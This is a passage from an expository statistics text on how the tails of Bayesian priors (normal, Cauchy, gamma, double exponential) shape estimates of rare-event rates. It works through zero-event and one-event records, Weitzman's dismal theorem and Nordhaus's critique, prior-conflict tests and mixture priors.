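The drug example had the opposite problem, because matching the Cauchy's scale to a standard deviation made the curve too wide in the middle. Comparing light and heavy tails can therefore mislead in either direction unless the analyst checks where the two curves agree.

The gamma prior's pull is limited when the observed rate is far below the prior mean, but it can still distort the estimate. If a player hit 2 home runs in 2,000 times at bat, the observed rate would be 0.001. The prior would add up to 6 home runs to those 2, and the posterior mean would be 0.0038, nearly four times the observed rate.

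### Why tails matter most when events are few

The identity also shows when the choice of tail can be ignored. Suppose an expert's quartiles are about half and twice the median, and the observed rate is 100 times the median. The table shows the posterior mean as a percentage of the observed rate. All the priors have the same median and ratio between quartiles.

| Events observed | Gamma | Normal on the log-rate | Logistic on the log-rate | Cauchy on the log-rate |
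|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3% | 16.8% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| 30 | 24.7% | 85.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 300 | 76.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

With 3 events, the four answers range from 4 to 84 times the expert's median. With 300 events, the three priors on the log-rate agree to within 2%. The normal prior in effect removes 2.5 of the 3 events and 4.6 of the 300, so it removes more events as the data accumulate, but its share of the count falls from most of it to about 1.5%. Even if the observed rate were 10,000 times the expert's median, a normal prior would remove only about 9 of 300 events, or 3%.

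A prior's pull on a count can therefore be unbounded but negligible in practice, and with hundreds of events it matters little whether the prior on the log-rate is normal or Cauchy. But the gamma prior still removes almost a quarter of the 300 events, so it can make a large difference even when data are plentiful. This is a strong reason to avoid it when an expert might be wrong by a factor of 100.

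The first row is the most relevant to rare events. Three events are enough to satisfy the theorem's condition and make the experts' median look badly wrong, but the estimate still varies by a factor of 20 depending on the shape of the prior. The theorem guarantees what happens as the conflict grows without limit, but it gives little indication of how close a few events bring the posterior to that limit, and even less for a single event.

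### When the unknown is itself a scale

Scale parameters, such as the mean time between failures or the typical size of an error, stretch the data instead of shifting them. For these parameters, Andrade and O'Hagan proved that heavy tails lead only to partial rejection of a distant observation. If the observation's tail has credence ρ+1, it leaves behind a factor of θ^ρ, which favours larger values of the scale θ. The theorem requires the rest of the information about θ to have a finite moment of order slightly higher than ρ, which ensures that the limiting posterior is a proper distribution.

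Andrade and O'Hagan show the size of the effect by estimating an unknown standard deviation from the observations 1, 2, 2, 4 and a fifth value that they move outwards. With Student-t errors on four degrees of freedom, the posterior mean is 2.69 without the fifth value. As that value grows, the mean rises and then levels off at 4.76, changing little once the value passes about 45. The posterior standard deviation increases from 0.94 to 2.40. With normal errors, the posterior mean grows without limit and reaches about 35 when the fifth value is 100. Partial rejection therefore limits the outlier's influence, but still leaves the estimate 77% higher than it would be without the outlier.

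They also reverse the roles. If the prior for θ has a tail of credence ρ+1 and the data lie far beyond its centre, the prior reduces in the limit to a factor of θ^(−(ρ+1)). This factor does not depend on the expert's best guess or range, but it still favours smaller values.

For a Poisson rate, this remaining factor removes a fixed number of events from the count. A density proportional to θ^(−(ρ+1)) becomes e^(−ρη) on the log scale, where its logarithm has slope −ρ, so by the identity above the number removed is exactly ρ for any count larger than ρ. If an analyst puts the positive half of a Cauchy distribution directly on the rate, ρ is 1. The posterior mean is then what the data would give with one event fewer, however far the data lie above the expert's range. This lowers the estimate by a third after 3 events and by 0.3% after 300.

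Complete rejection requires a power-law tail on the log-rate. A Cauchy prior on the log-rate gives the rate θ a density that falls roughly like 1/(θ(log θ)²). *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* uses the same kind of tail to remove an outlier's influence completely. The tail is so heavy that the prior mean of the rate is infinite. The expert's median and quartiles remain well defined, but the prior cannot give an analyst a finite expected number of events before any data arrive.

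## What happens after no events or a single event

The theorem for heavy-tailed priors requires at least one event, but records of rare events often contain none. A unit-year is one year of operation of one machine, plant or other system that can fail, so 100 machines running for ten years make 1,000 unit-years. If events occur at a rate of λ per unit-year, the probability of none in t unit-years is e^(−tλ). For 1,000 unit-years, that probability is 0.00005 at a rate of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.001, 0.90 at 0.0001 and 0.999 at one in a million. The theorem needs an event because, without one, the likelihood is almost flat below a rate of about 0.0001. The data then rule out high rates but cannot distinguish a rate of one event in a million unit-years from one in a trillion.

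When a prior is rejected because it conflicts with the data, a flat prior on the log-rate normally takes its place. After no events, that flat prior does not give a valid posterior, so a conflict moves the posterior below the expert's estimate but not towards any particular value. The posterior is then the expert's prior with its upper part cut off, and the prior's lower tail determines how the probability spreads over the low rates.

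Astone and D'Agostini (1999), in *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, faced this problem in the search for bursts of gravitational waves. They divide the likelihood at each rate by its value at a rate of zero to show how the data change the relative belief in each rate. When a search finds nothing, the ratio is close to 1 for low rates, so relative beliefs among them barely change, and it falls to 0 for high rates. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) adds that someone who already believes the rate is in the low region, where the ratio is flat, learns nothing from the experiment, and that an upper limit reported there can mislead.

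Flat priors do not solve this problem. A prior that is flat on the log-rate needs a floor, the lowest rate the analyst allows. After 1,000 unit-years without an event, a floor of one in a million gives a posterior median of about 0.000024, and a floor of one in a billion gives about 0.00000075. The floor therefore largely determines the estimate, even if the analyst chose it for computational convenience.

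A prior that is flat on the rate itself gives a finite but odd answer. Astone and D'Agostini consider a month with no candidate events. The flat prior then gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 events a month, which researchers would readily publish as an upper limit. The same posterior gives a 99% probability that the rate is above 0.01 events a month, but Astone and D'Agostini expect few researchers to endorse that claim.

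### No events in 1,000 unit-years

Suppose an expert's median is one event per unit-year and their 95th percentile is ten. The record then shows no events in 1,000 unit-years. The figures for this example and the later one-event example come from applying Bayes' rule numerically, not from a published study.

A lognormal prior with these two percentiles has a standard deviation s of 1.40 on the log scale, so s² is 1.96. The log posterior density of the log-rate is −1000λ − (log λ)²/(2s²), apart from a constant. Setting its slope to zero gives the equation for the peak:

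1000λ = −(log λ)/s².

At λ = 0.003 the left side is 3.00 and the right side is 2.96, so the peak is very close to 0.003. The posterior median is 0.0027. At the peak, the probability of seeing no events in 1,000 unit-years is only about 5%, so the lognormal prior keeps the estimate close to the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data.

A Cauchy prior on the log-rate with the same two percentiles has a scale of 0.365. Far from its centre, the probability beyond a given distance is inversely proportional to that distance, so half of the probability beyond a cut-off lies more than twice as far from the centre as the cut-off. The likelihood falls gradually as the rate increases, reaching one half at a rate of 0.00069, which is a reasonable cut-off. That rate is 7.27 below the expert's median on the log scale. Doubling this distance to 14.5 gives a posterior median of about 0.00000048.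 Numerical integration gives 0.00000046, or one event in about two million unit-years.

The table adds two more priors with the same median and 95th percentile. The double exponential has a rate of 1 on the log scale, and the gamma has a shape of 0.44. The last column shows how many events each prior effectively adds to the empty record, calculated from the identity for Poisson counts.

| Prior | Posterior median | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | Events added |
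|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal on the log-rate | 0.0027 | 0.0030 | 0.0061 | 3.0 |
| Double exponential on the log-rate | 0.00069 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 1.0 |
| Gamma | 0.00018 | 0.00044 | 0.0018 | 0.44 |
| Cauchy on the log-rate | 0.00000046 | 0.00014 | 0.0008 | 0.14 |

The four priors give upper bounds that differ by a factor of about seven and medians that differ by a factor of about 6,000. The upper bound depends mostly on where the likelihood falls off at high rates, and the likelihood is the same for all four priors. The median depends on how each prior distributes probability over low rates that the expert never discussed.

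The Cauchy posterior is also hard to summarise. Its mean is 300 times its median, because the small share of probability near the cut-off contributes almost all of the mean. It also gives a 31% probability to rates below one event in 14 billion unit-years, roughly the age of the universe, up from 0.5% under the prior. Few people whose best guess was one event a year would accept either probability.

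With heavy tails on the low side, raising the expert's estimate lowers the posterior median. On a log scale, the posterior median lies as far below the cut-off as the expert's median lies above it, so raising the expert's median from 1 to 10 lowers the Cauchy posterior median by a factor of about ten. Under the lognormal prior, the same change raises the peak from 0.0030 to 0.0040. A distant heavy-tailed prior loses its influence when the theorem applies, but here it still moves the median, and in the wrong direction. This happens because, under a Cauchy prior, the larger the minimum error implied by the data, the more the expert's actual error is likely to exceed it.

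The lognormal prior avoids that problem, but its posterior is too narrow when the data conflict with the prior. Under the lognormal, the chance of seeing no events in 1,000 unit-years was about one in 280,000, compared with one in 63 under the Cauchy. Seeing no events should therefore make an analyst doubt the lognormal prior, yet the posterior's 95% interval runs only from 0.0008 to 0.007.

### Lower tails hidden in beta priors

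Analysts who use a beta or gamma prior also choose its lower tail when they set the shape parameter, often without noticing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in 15 of every 10,000. A common shortcut, the Rule of Three, puts the 95% upper bound on the reaction rate at 3 divided by the number of patients, or 1.8%. A uniform prior gives nearly the same bound. But among symmetric beta priors, several of which statisticians call noninformative, the bound falls from 1.8% towards zero as the shape parameter shrinks.

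Kerman (2011) gives an extreme case. For any small threshold, a symmetric beta prior with a small enough shape parameter makes it almost certain, after a single trial without an event, that the event's probability is below that threshold. One trial cannot justify that certainty, so such a prior is hardly noninformative.

Winkler and colleagues recommend an informative prior. Theirs has a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95th percentile of 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these judgements has a shape parameter of 0.042 and is equivalent to 28 imaginary patients. After 167 real patients with no reactions, the mean risk falls sevenfold, to 0.022%. That is a large drop for such weak evidence, since at the old agent's rate 167 patients would have produced 0.25 reactions on average, and none about 78% of the time.

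The drop comes from the lower tail. With a shape of 0.042, the density on the log-odds scale falls so slowly that the prior's median is about one in 700 million, although its mean is 1.5 in 1,000. Someone who agreed with the mean and the 95th percentile would probably not agree that there is an even chance the risk is below one in 700 million. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) reports that with a similar prior, with a mean of 0.001 and a shape of 0.01, posterior intervals contained the true probability only about 10% of the time, even when the truth equalled the prior mean. The paper proposes choosing the two parameters so that the density concentrates around the target value. For rare events, an expert's mean and upper percentile are therefore not enough to choose a prior, and the analyst should at least check the median they imply.

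### One event against a low estimate

The upper tail matters in the opposite conflict. Suppose the expert's median is one event in 10,000 years and the 95th percentile is again ten times higher, at one in 1,000 years, but an event happens in the first year of operation.

The likelihood is now λe^(−λ), which peaks at one event a year and falls towards zero on both sides, so the theorem applies. For rates well below 1, the likelihood is almost proportional to λ. Multiplying a lognormal density by λ moves its centre up by s² on the log scale. Here s² is 1.96, so the median rises by a factor of e^1.96, or 7.1, from 0.0001 to 0.0007. For a gamma prior, the updating rule adds the count to the shape α and the exposure to the rate parameter β, so the mean goes from α/β to (α+1)/(β+1). Here α is 0.44 and β is about 1,770, so the mean slightly more than triples.

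| Prior | Prior median | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
| Normal on the log-rate | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |
| Double exponential on the log-rate | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| Cauchy on the log-rate | 0.0001 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

With the Cauchy prior, one event raises the median almost 4,000-fold, to about two events in five years. About 6% of the posterior probability remains below 0.001, where the expert had placed 95%.

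Between the expert's median and the observed rate, the likelihood of one event rises in proportion to λ while the prior density on the log scale falls, and the posterior depends on which changes faster. The lognormal prior, which is normal on the log scale, falls faster far from its centre, so the posterior stays near the expert's median. The Cauchy falls more slowly, so the posterior moves to the data. The double exponential in this example falls at exactly the rate the likelihood rises, so its posterior spreads almost evenly over the four orders of magnitude between the expert's median and the observed rate. A second event in the same year would bring its posterior mean close to 1, but would raise the lognormal's posterior median only another sevenfold, to about 0.005.

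Astone and D'Agostini describe a similarly slow change of belief. In their example, a sceptic's prior for the rate of gravitational-wave bursts is lognormal, centred on 0.0001 a day with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. A simulated search finds 38 coincident signals where background noise alone should produce 20. The sceptic's probability that the rate is at least 0.01 a day rises from 0.003% to 0.9%. It takes about 20 repetitions of such evidence to move the centre of the sceptic's belief to the simulated rate of 0.018 a day. They attribute this to the lognormal's rapidly falling tail and suggest that experienced physicists have flatter tails in mind. That is their impression of colleagues rather than a measurement, but it seems very unlikely that a physicist would need 20 repetitions to be persuaded.

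The Cauchy's response can be just as hard to accept. Before any data, it gave a 1.4% chance of at least one event in the first year, about 50 times the lognormal's figure. It also gave a 1% chance that the rate was above 11 events a year, a rate about 110,000 times the expert's median. If an expert finds those numbers absurd, their beliefs call for a prior with a tail between the lognormal's and the Cauchy's.

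The jump also requires the event to be real. If false reports arrive at a rate of b a year, the likelihood of one report is proportional to (λ+b)e^(−λ), which levels off at b as λ approaches zero. The likelihood then no longer falls to zero at low rates, just as after no events, and the theorem's condition fails. With the Cauchy prior and b = 0.01, there is an 84% probability that the report is false, and the posterior median is 0.00011, hardly above the expert's original figure. A real event and a false report become equally probable when b is about 0.002, or one false report in 500 years. That rate is enough to make the response to a single event uncertain, and few reporting systems could demonstrate a lower one.

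### Two tails, two choices

Only the lower half of the prior matters after no events, and only the upper half matters after an event far above the expert's estimate. An analyst can therefore join the lower half of one distribution to the upper half of another at the median. The table applies this to the two examples. All four priors have the same median and the same 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Below the median | Above the median | Posterior median after no events in 1,000 unit-years (prior median 1) | Posterior median after one event in a year (prior median 0.0001) |
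|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.0027 | 0.0007 |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.0027 | 0.4 |
| Cauchy | Normal | 0.0000005 | 0.0007 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 0.0000005 | 0.4 |

The theory allows such mixtures. Fúquene and colleagues assume symmetric priors in the general version of their theorem, but they note that they do so only to simplify the presentation.

An exponential lower tail whose density falls at rate *a* on the log scale in effect adds *a* events to an empty record, however long that record becomes. With *a* = 1, all rates below the expert's median are equally likely, the posterior mean is 1/t, and the 95% upper bound is the Rule of Three. A normal lower tail adds 3 events after 1,000 unit-years and about 6 after a million, while a Cauchy adds fewer as the record grows. An exponential lower tail seems a sensible default for an expert with no theory about very low rates, because the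 estimate then falls in inverse proportion to the exposure.

*Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* similarly recommends a gamma prior with a shape slightly above 1, whose density vanishes at zero, when physics rules out a rate of zero but leaves its order of magnitude unknown. If the event may be impossible, the expert should state a separate probability for that. Suppose an expert sets this probability at 1% and otherwise holds the lognormal prior with a median of one event a year. After the 1,000 unit-years without an event, the probability that the event is impossible rises to more than 99.9%. This conclusion is drastic, but it follows from a belief that the expert stated and can reconsider, whereas a Cauchy lower tail leads to similar conclusions because of the curve chosen.

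Another option is to avoid choosing a full prior. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) does this for robots whose missions include events too rare to have occurred yet. Its method needs only partial knowledge about the rate and calculates the range of estimates over every prior consistent with that knowledge. The range is only as informative as the partial knowledge. In the example with no events, priors with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10 can produce any posterior mean between 0 and 1, because half of the prior probability can lie anywhere below the median. The range becomes useful only if the expert also makes a judgement about low rates.

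### Do unequal tails smuggle in caution?

If a prior has a heavy tail above the median and a lighter one below it, a single event can raise the estimated rate several thousandfold, while a long record without events lowers it only gradually. A critic can reasonably suspect that the analyst chose these tails because underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it. That difference in harm is a reason to act carefully, but it isn't evidence about the rate. If the critic is right, a decision-maker who also gives extra weight to severe outcomes would count the same concern twice.

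Winkler and colleagues show how such caution can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one newborn in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. The probability that Casey had it depended on the test's false-positive rate, but the programme had not recorded any false positives. A "conservative" analyst might set that rate at the Rule of Three's upper bound, 3/13,000, which would make the probability that Casey was ill less than 2%. Winkler and colleagues' own prior, based on information about the test and advice from medical experts, gave a false-positive rate of 1/14,000 and a probability of illness of 5.3%. Overestimating the false-positive rate would therefore have made Casey's illness seem about a third as likely. They conclude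 that an analyst should be candid in the prior and report the whole posterior, without building caution into either.

Their argument rules out choosing tails solely by the consequences of errors, but it does not show that an expert's candid tails would be equal. A Cauchy prior that is symmetric on the log scale, with a median of one event a year, assigns 0.5% probability to a rate below one event in 14 billion years and 0.5% to a rate above 14 billion events a year. An expert may have good reasons to reject both figures, and the reasons may be stronger for one than the other. Equipment wears out and operators make mistakes, which may keep a failure rate above some minimum, while an unrecognised design flaw could raise it enormously. Other experts can dispute these claims about how failures happen.

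Fúquene and colleagues argue that technical criteria should settle the tails an expert cannot specify. This argument is less helpful here, because it works best when the data eventually make the choice of tail unimportant, as they do after many events. After no events, the choice of lower tail changes the median by a factor of thousands, and the difference grows as the record gets longer without an event. The choice therefore needs to be justified by knowledge of the subject.

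An analyst can check whether a prior includes preferences by imagining that the events were unexpected cures instead of failures, with the same expert, record and knowledge of causes. If the analyst would then swap the prior's two tails, it includes preferences, which should be moved to the decision. Otherwise the prior represents a belief, which may still be wrong. If the analyst also publishes the likelihood separately, as Astone and D'Agostini recommend for searches that find nothing, readers who disagree with the prior can substitute their own.

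## What heavy tails cost

Many decisions about rare events depend on an expected value, such as the average number of accidents a year. A prior with a heavy tail on the log scale can match an expert's median and quartiles exactly and still make that average enormous or infinite.

### Rates with no finite mean

Suppose the log-rate η has a Student-t prior with d degrees of freedom. The mean rate is the integral of e^η times the prior density, and for large η this product behaves like e^η/η^(d+1). The exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the mean is infinite for every d. Even a Student-t with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal on a graph, gives an infinite mean rate, as a Cauchy does. A normal prior with variance τ² gives a finite mean rate, equal to the median rate multiplied by e^(τ²/2). A double exponential prior gives a finite mean rate only if its tail decays at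 a rate greater than 1.

The posterior mean becomes finite after any exposure t, because the Poisson likelihood contains the factor e^(−tλ). But it can still be far from the expert's estimates. The earlier expert gave a median of one event in 10,000 years and a 95th percentile ten times higher. The lognormal prior with these percentiles has a mean of 0.00027 events a year. With the Cauchy prior on the log-rate, a week without an event gives a posterior mean of about 0.04 a year, 400 times the expert's median. A year without an event lowers it to 0.0017. These means depend more on the length of the record than on the expert's best guess.

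A probability cannot exceed 1, so a prior on it always has a mean, but the tails still affect that mean. The priors in this table all have a median of 1% and quartiles of about 0.4% and 2.7%, which match those of a Cauchy prior with scale 1 on the log-odds.

| Prior on the log-odds | Mean probability | Chance that the probability exceeds one half |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Double exponential | 4.6% | 2.1% |
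| Cauchy | 8.7% | 6.8% |

For an event that can happen only once, the mean probability under the prior is the probability of the event, so a decision-maker would multiply it by the loss. Replacing the normal prior with the Cauchy more than triples this mean. About 70% of the mean under the Cauchy comes from probabilities above one half, which an expert whose best guess is 1% may never have considered.

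### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman based an argument about climate policy on a missing mean of this kind. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he sets today's consumption at 1 and writes Y for the logarithm of future consumption. He assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures aversion to risk, so an extra unit is worth more when people have less. The present value of one guaranteed unit in the future is then proportional to the average of e^(−γY).

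If Y is normal with a known standard deviation, this average is finite. If people must instead learn the standard deviation from n past observations, starting from a power-law prior, averaging over the remaining uncertainty makes the predictive distribution of Y a Student-t. Its lower tail decays only as a power of |Y|, while e^(−γY) grows exponentially as Y falls, so the average is infinite however large n is. The calculation is the same as for the mean rate, with −γY in place of the log-rate.

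To obtain a finite figure, Weitzman assumes that consumption cannot fall below a floor. He derives the floor from how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the value that economists place on preventing a death. With γ = 2, a value of 100 times annual consumption per person implies a floor at about 1% of today's consumption, and a value of 1,000 times implies 0.1%. The dismal theorem states that as this value rises and the floor falls, the present value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit, for any fixed amount of data. If the floor is held fixed instead, enough data bring the present value close to its true level.

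His climate example uses the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of greenhouse gases. He puts the chance of more than 10°C at roughly 5%, and of more than 20°C at roughly 1%, based on 22 published studies and an allowance for further releases of carbon from soils and the seabed. He calls these figures extremely crude, but argues that such uncertainty is a reason to take the extremes more seriously.

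### Objections to the theorem

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, was the main critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters but concludes that the theorem's conditions are too limited to apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) examines two of these conditions: the value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption must fall slowly enough.

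He finds the consequences of unlimited value absurd. A society with these preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). He proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

To estimate the tail, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The frequency of large falls declined roughly as a power of their size, with an exponent of 4.2 across all the disasters and about 2.4 for the most extreme ones. He argues that with an exponent of 3, the expected value of an extra unit would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This threshold seems to be one too high. His exponent describes the cumulative probability, and the density falls one power more slowly, so the expected value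 already becomes infinite at γ = 3. With an exponent of 2.4, the threshold is only slightly above the value of 2 that Weitzman uses. The historical record therefore still counts against the theorem, but less strongly than Nordhaus suggests.

The two economists also apply the power-law tail to different quantities. One applies it to the level of consumption, which gives the logarithm of consumption an exponential tail. Weitzman applies it to the logarithm itself, which makes the tail far heavier. Past disasters can't show which is right for events worse than any on record.

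Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagree about how to combine studies. Nordhaus objects that averaging the 95th percentiles of 22 studies exaggerates the uncertainty if the studies contain independent information. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that most climate scientists would regard the studies as different models rather than repeated observations from one model. As with a panel of experts, the answer depends on how much the sources share their errors.

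### Truncation and bounded losses

An analyst can make any mean finite by cutting off the tail. Nordhaus uses temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice to argue for a limit of about 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, and cites a result by Costello and colleagues that such a limit makes the mean finite. Weitzman had already accepted that a cut-off does this, but objected that the answer then depends on a number that nobody understands well.

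The Cauchy prior for the rate of one event in 10,000 years supports his claim. Capping the rate at 1, 10 or 100 events a year gives prior means of about 0.002, 0.011 and 0.07. Raising the cap from 1 to 100 restores less than half a percentage point of probability and hardly changes the median, but it multiplies the mean by nearly 40. If an analyst must report a mean rate from such a prior, the cap needs as much justification as the expert's best guess.

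Limiting the loss works better when the loss has a natural maximum. If a catastrophe can happen only once and would cause a loss of L, the expected loss is L times the mean probability, so it cannot exceed L. In the example above, the choice between normal and Cauchy tails then changes the answer by a factor of about three, which is uncomfortable but manageable. Weitzman would reply that nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes are either. He points out that small changes in the assumed damage from extreme warming lead to very different policies, and that Nordhaus's own models use the kind of preferences Nordhaus criticises. Still, the size of a loss is easier to debate than where to cut off a distribution.

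Nordhaus also offers a practical test of whether the tail matters to a decision. A planner deciding how far buildings must stand from a fault line could first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening in a year, then include those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. The planner can ignore the rest of the tail if the recommended distance settles, but if it keeps growing, the tail determines the policy. He adds that an infinite expected loss need not affect a decision, because perhaps no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes.

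### Hidden conflicts

Even when every mean is finite, a heavy-tailed prior can have almost no effect on the posterior. With an observation 20 standard errors from the prior's centre, the matched Cauchy prior gives almost the same posterior as a flat prior. A reader who sees only the posterior can't tell that the analyst consulted an expert whose opinion conflicted with the data. A normal prior doesn't reveal the conflict either, because the posterior averages the expert's opinion and the data.

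Fúquene and colleagues present automatic discarding as an advantage. They argue that prior information is easier to justify to regulators if it drops out when it conflicts with the trial. They accept that light-tailed priors might be adequate if everyone had unlimited time for sensitivity analyses, but they want the adjustment to follow directly from Bayes' theorem, which requires heavy tails. This is a reasonable way to choose an estimate, but it doesn't meet their referee's request that someone investigate the conflict. The rotavirus trials, for example, measured different outcomes, and an automatic adjustment cannot reveal that.

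Michael Evans and his co-authors recommend testing for conflict before reporting any conclusions. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, show why the test is informative. They mix the analyst's prior with a small share ε of any other distribution and ask how much the posterior could change. Let r be the largest factor by which the data raise the prior density at any value, and let ε* = ε/(1−ε). The added distribution can then take up to

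ε*r / (1 + ε*r)

of the posterior probability.

For a normal prior and a normal observation, both with a standard deviation of 1, r is √2 × e^(x²/4), where x is the distance between the prior mean and the observation. If ε is 1%, the added distribution can make up at most 1.8% of the posterior when x is 1, 44% when x is 4 and 99% when x is 6. So a 1% doubt about the prior is harmless when the sources agree but can determine the result when they conflict. The analyst can use this test to judge whether the choice of tails needs defending.

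If the test finds a conflict, the analyst can replace the prior with a less informative one, using a method by Evans and Jang that Al-Labadi and Evans point to. But changing the prior after seeing the data makes the final posterior harder to interpret, because the data have then influenced both the prior and the likelihood. It seems better to choose heavy tails in advance and publish the test result with the posterior, so that readers know when the data have overridden the expert's opinion.

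### Simulations of moderate conflict

The theorems describe very large conflicts, but real ones are often moderate. Simulations can show how much accuracy a heavy-tailed prior gains or loses when the conflict is moderate.

Tarima, Calderazzo and Homan (2025), in *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing*, studied a case where an analyst has 1,000 current observations and can borrow from 100,000 external ones. The two datasets may have different means, and the conflict is the difference between those means. They compared a normal prior for this difference with a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, both centred on zero with a scale of one standard error of the current mean. Another method, test-then-pool, combines the two datasets unless a significance test at the 5% level detects a difference.

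The table shows each method's average error divided by the average error of an analyst who ignores the external data. Values below 1 mean that borrowing helped.

| How the conflicts were distributed, in standard errors | Normal prior | Student-t prior | Test-then-pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double exponential, scale 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Student-t, three degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
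| Normal, standard deviation 1.7 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Uniform, between −32 and 32 | 7.91 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

When conflicts were small, the Student-t prior lost a substantial part of the benefit of borrowing. In the second row, the normal prior reduced the error by 32% and the Student-t by 20%. When conflicts could be very large, the normal prior made the error almost eight times worse than ignoring the external data, while the Student-t made it only 2% worse. According to its formula, the normal prior produces a larger error than the current data alone once the conflict exceeds about 1.7 standard errors.

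The Student-t prior did not perform best even when the conflicts followed exactly the distribution it assumes. One reason may be that Tarima and colleagues, for convenience, used the peak of the posterior as the estimate instead of its mean. None of the methods they tested was best at every size of conflict. The Student-t did outperform test-then-pool in all five rows, which suggests using a conflict test to flag conflict rather than to decide whether to pool. Tarima and colleagues also found that if a test must keep its false-positive rate at 2.5% however large the conflict, borrowing by any method cannot improve its chance of detecting a real effect.

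Kadhem (2026), in *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials*, simulated ten medical centres, one of which supplied bad data. Each centre measured a blood marker 200 times, with typical values of about 50, but 60% of the readings at the bad centre were 100 units too high. The model estimated the offset between each centre's readings and those of a reference centre, and pulled the offsets towards a common value. The table compares three priors for the offsets, using only the centres with sound data.

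| Prior for the offsets | Share of 95% intervals containing the target | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal) | 30.6% | 4.21 |
| Student-t, three degrees of freedom | 91.7% | 1.15 |
| Laplace (double exponential) | 97.2% | 1.09 |

With a normal prior, the bad centre shifted the common value, which worsened the estimates for the other centres. The Laplace and Student-t priors largely prevented this. The evidence for preferring the Laplace to the Student-t is weak, because Kadhem ran only 20 replications. Each had nine sound centres, so the two percentages correspond to 175 and 165 intervals out of 180. Kadhem attributes the difference to the Laplace's sharp peak and writes that the Student-t keeps some of the normal's unbounded influence. But when the scale is known, the theory gives no reason to expect this ranking, because a Student-t prior's influence fades in a large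 conflict while the Laplace's only levels off.

Bad data explain only part of the normal prior's poor coverage. In a companion simulation of the same size, its intervals contained the target only 80.0% of the time even when no centre had bad data. The Laplace prior's advantage in average error was also smaller when fewer readings were bad. When 30% of one centre's readings were bad in the companion simulation, the average error was 1.16 with the normal prior and 1.06 with the Laplace, compared with 3.80 and 1.06 when 60% were bad. With no bad readings, the Laplace's error was 8% larger than the normal's.

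Kadhem then added errors to real blood measurements from nine rounds of an American health survey. Raising 60% of the readings in three rounds cut the normal prior's coverage of the other rounds from 66% to zero, while the Laplace prior's stayed at 94%. However, Kadhem kept the variances estimated from the clean data. Re-estimating them would have given the bad rounds less weight and partly protected the normal model, so the result is a worst case.

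### Mixtures of two priors

An analyst can use a weighted mixture of the expert's prior and a much wider one instead of a single heavy-tailed curve. Molenaar (1980), in *An insurance policy against unexpected data*, describes the wider part as insurance. His own prior for the share of women among students at the University of Groningen was a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 40, which has a mean of one third. He then imagined a random sample of 100 students with only 10 women.

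Ordinary updating gives a posterior mean of 0.19 and a 71% chance that a second sample of 100 would contain between 15 and 25 women. Molenaar found this unconvincing because he expected about 10 women if his prior was wrong, or just over 30 if the first sample was a fluke. He therefore used a mixture of two priors, with a weight of 80% on his original prior and 20% on a broad beta prior with both parameters equal to 2.

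Bayes' rule updates the weights as well as the two parts. It multiplies each weight by the probability that its part gave to the data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the data show 10 women in 100, the weight of the original prior falls from 80% to about 9%, and the posterior mean is 0.12. If they show 33 women in 100, the weight rises from 80% to about 94%. Reporting these weights partly addresses the complaint about hidden conflicts, because they show readers directly how much the expert's prior still contributes to the posterior.

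This protection reduces accuracy when the original prior was right. By Molenaar's rule of thumb, the loss is about 5% of the expected squared error in this example. But he warns that the loss becomes very large when the prior is specific and the data are few, as is often the case with records of rare events.

A mixture of two normals also has different tails from a Student-t. Far from the centre only the wider normal matters, so the prior's pull on the estimate stays a small fixed fraction of the conflict instead of fading as the conflict grows. If the mixture is a prior on a log-rate, the mean of the rate is finite but can be very large. When the wider normal has a weight of 10% and a standard deviation of 5, the mean is about 27,000 times the median.

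Making the wider part almost flat can give weight back to the expert's prior even when that prior conflicts with the data. A very wide distribution spreads its probability so thinly that it gives almost none to any particular result, so it can predict the data even worse than the expert's prior does. Statisticians call this effect Lindley's paradox.

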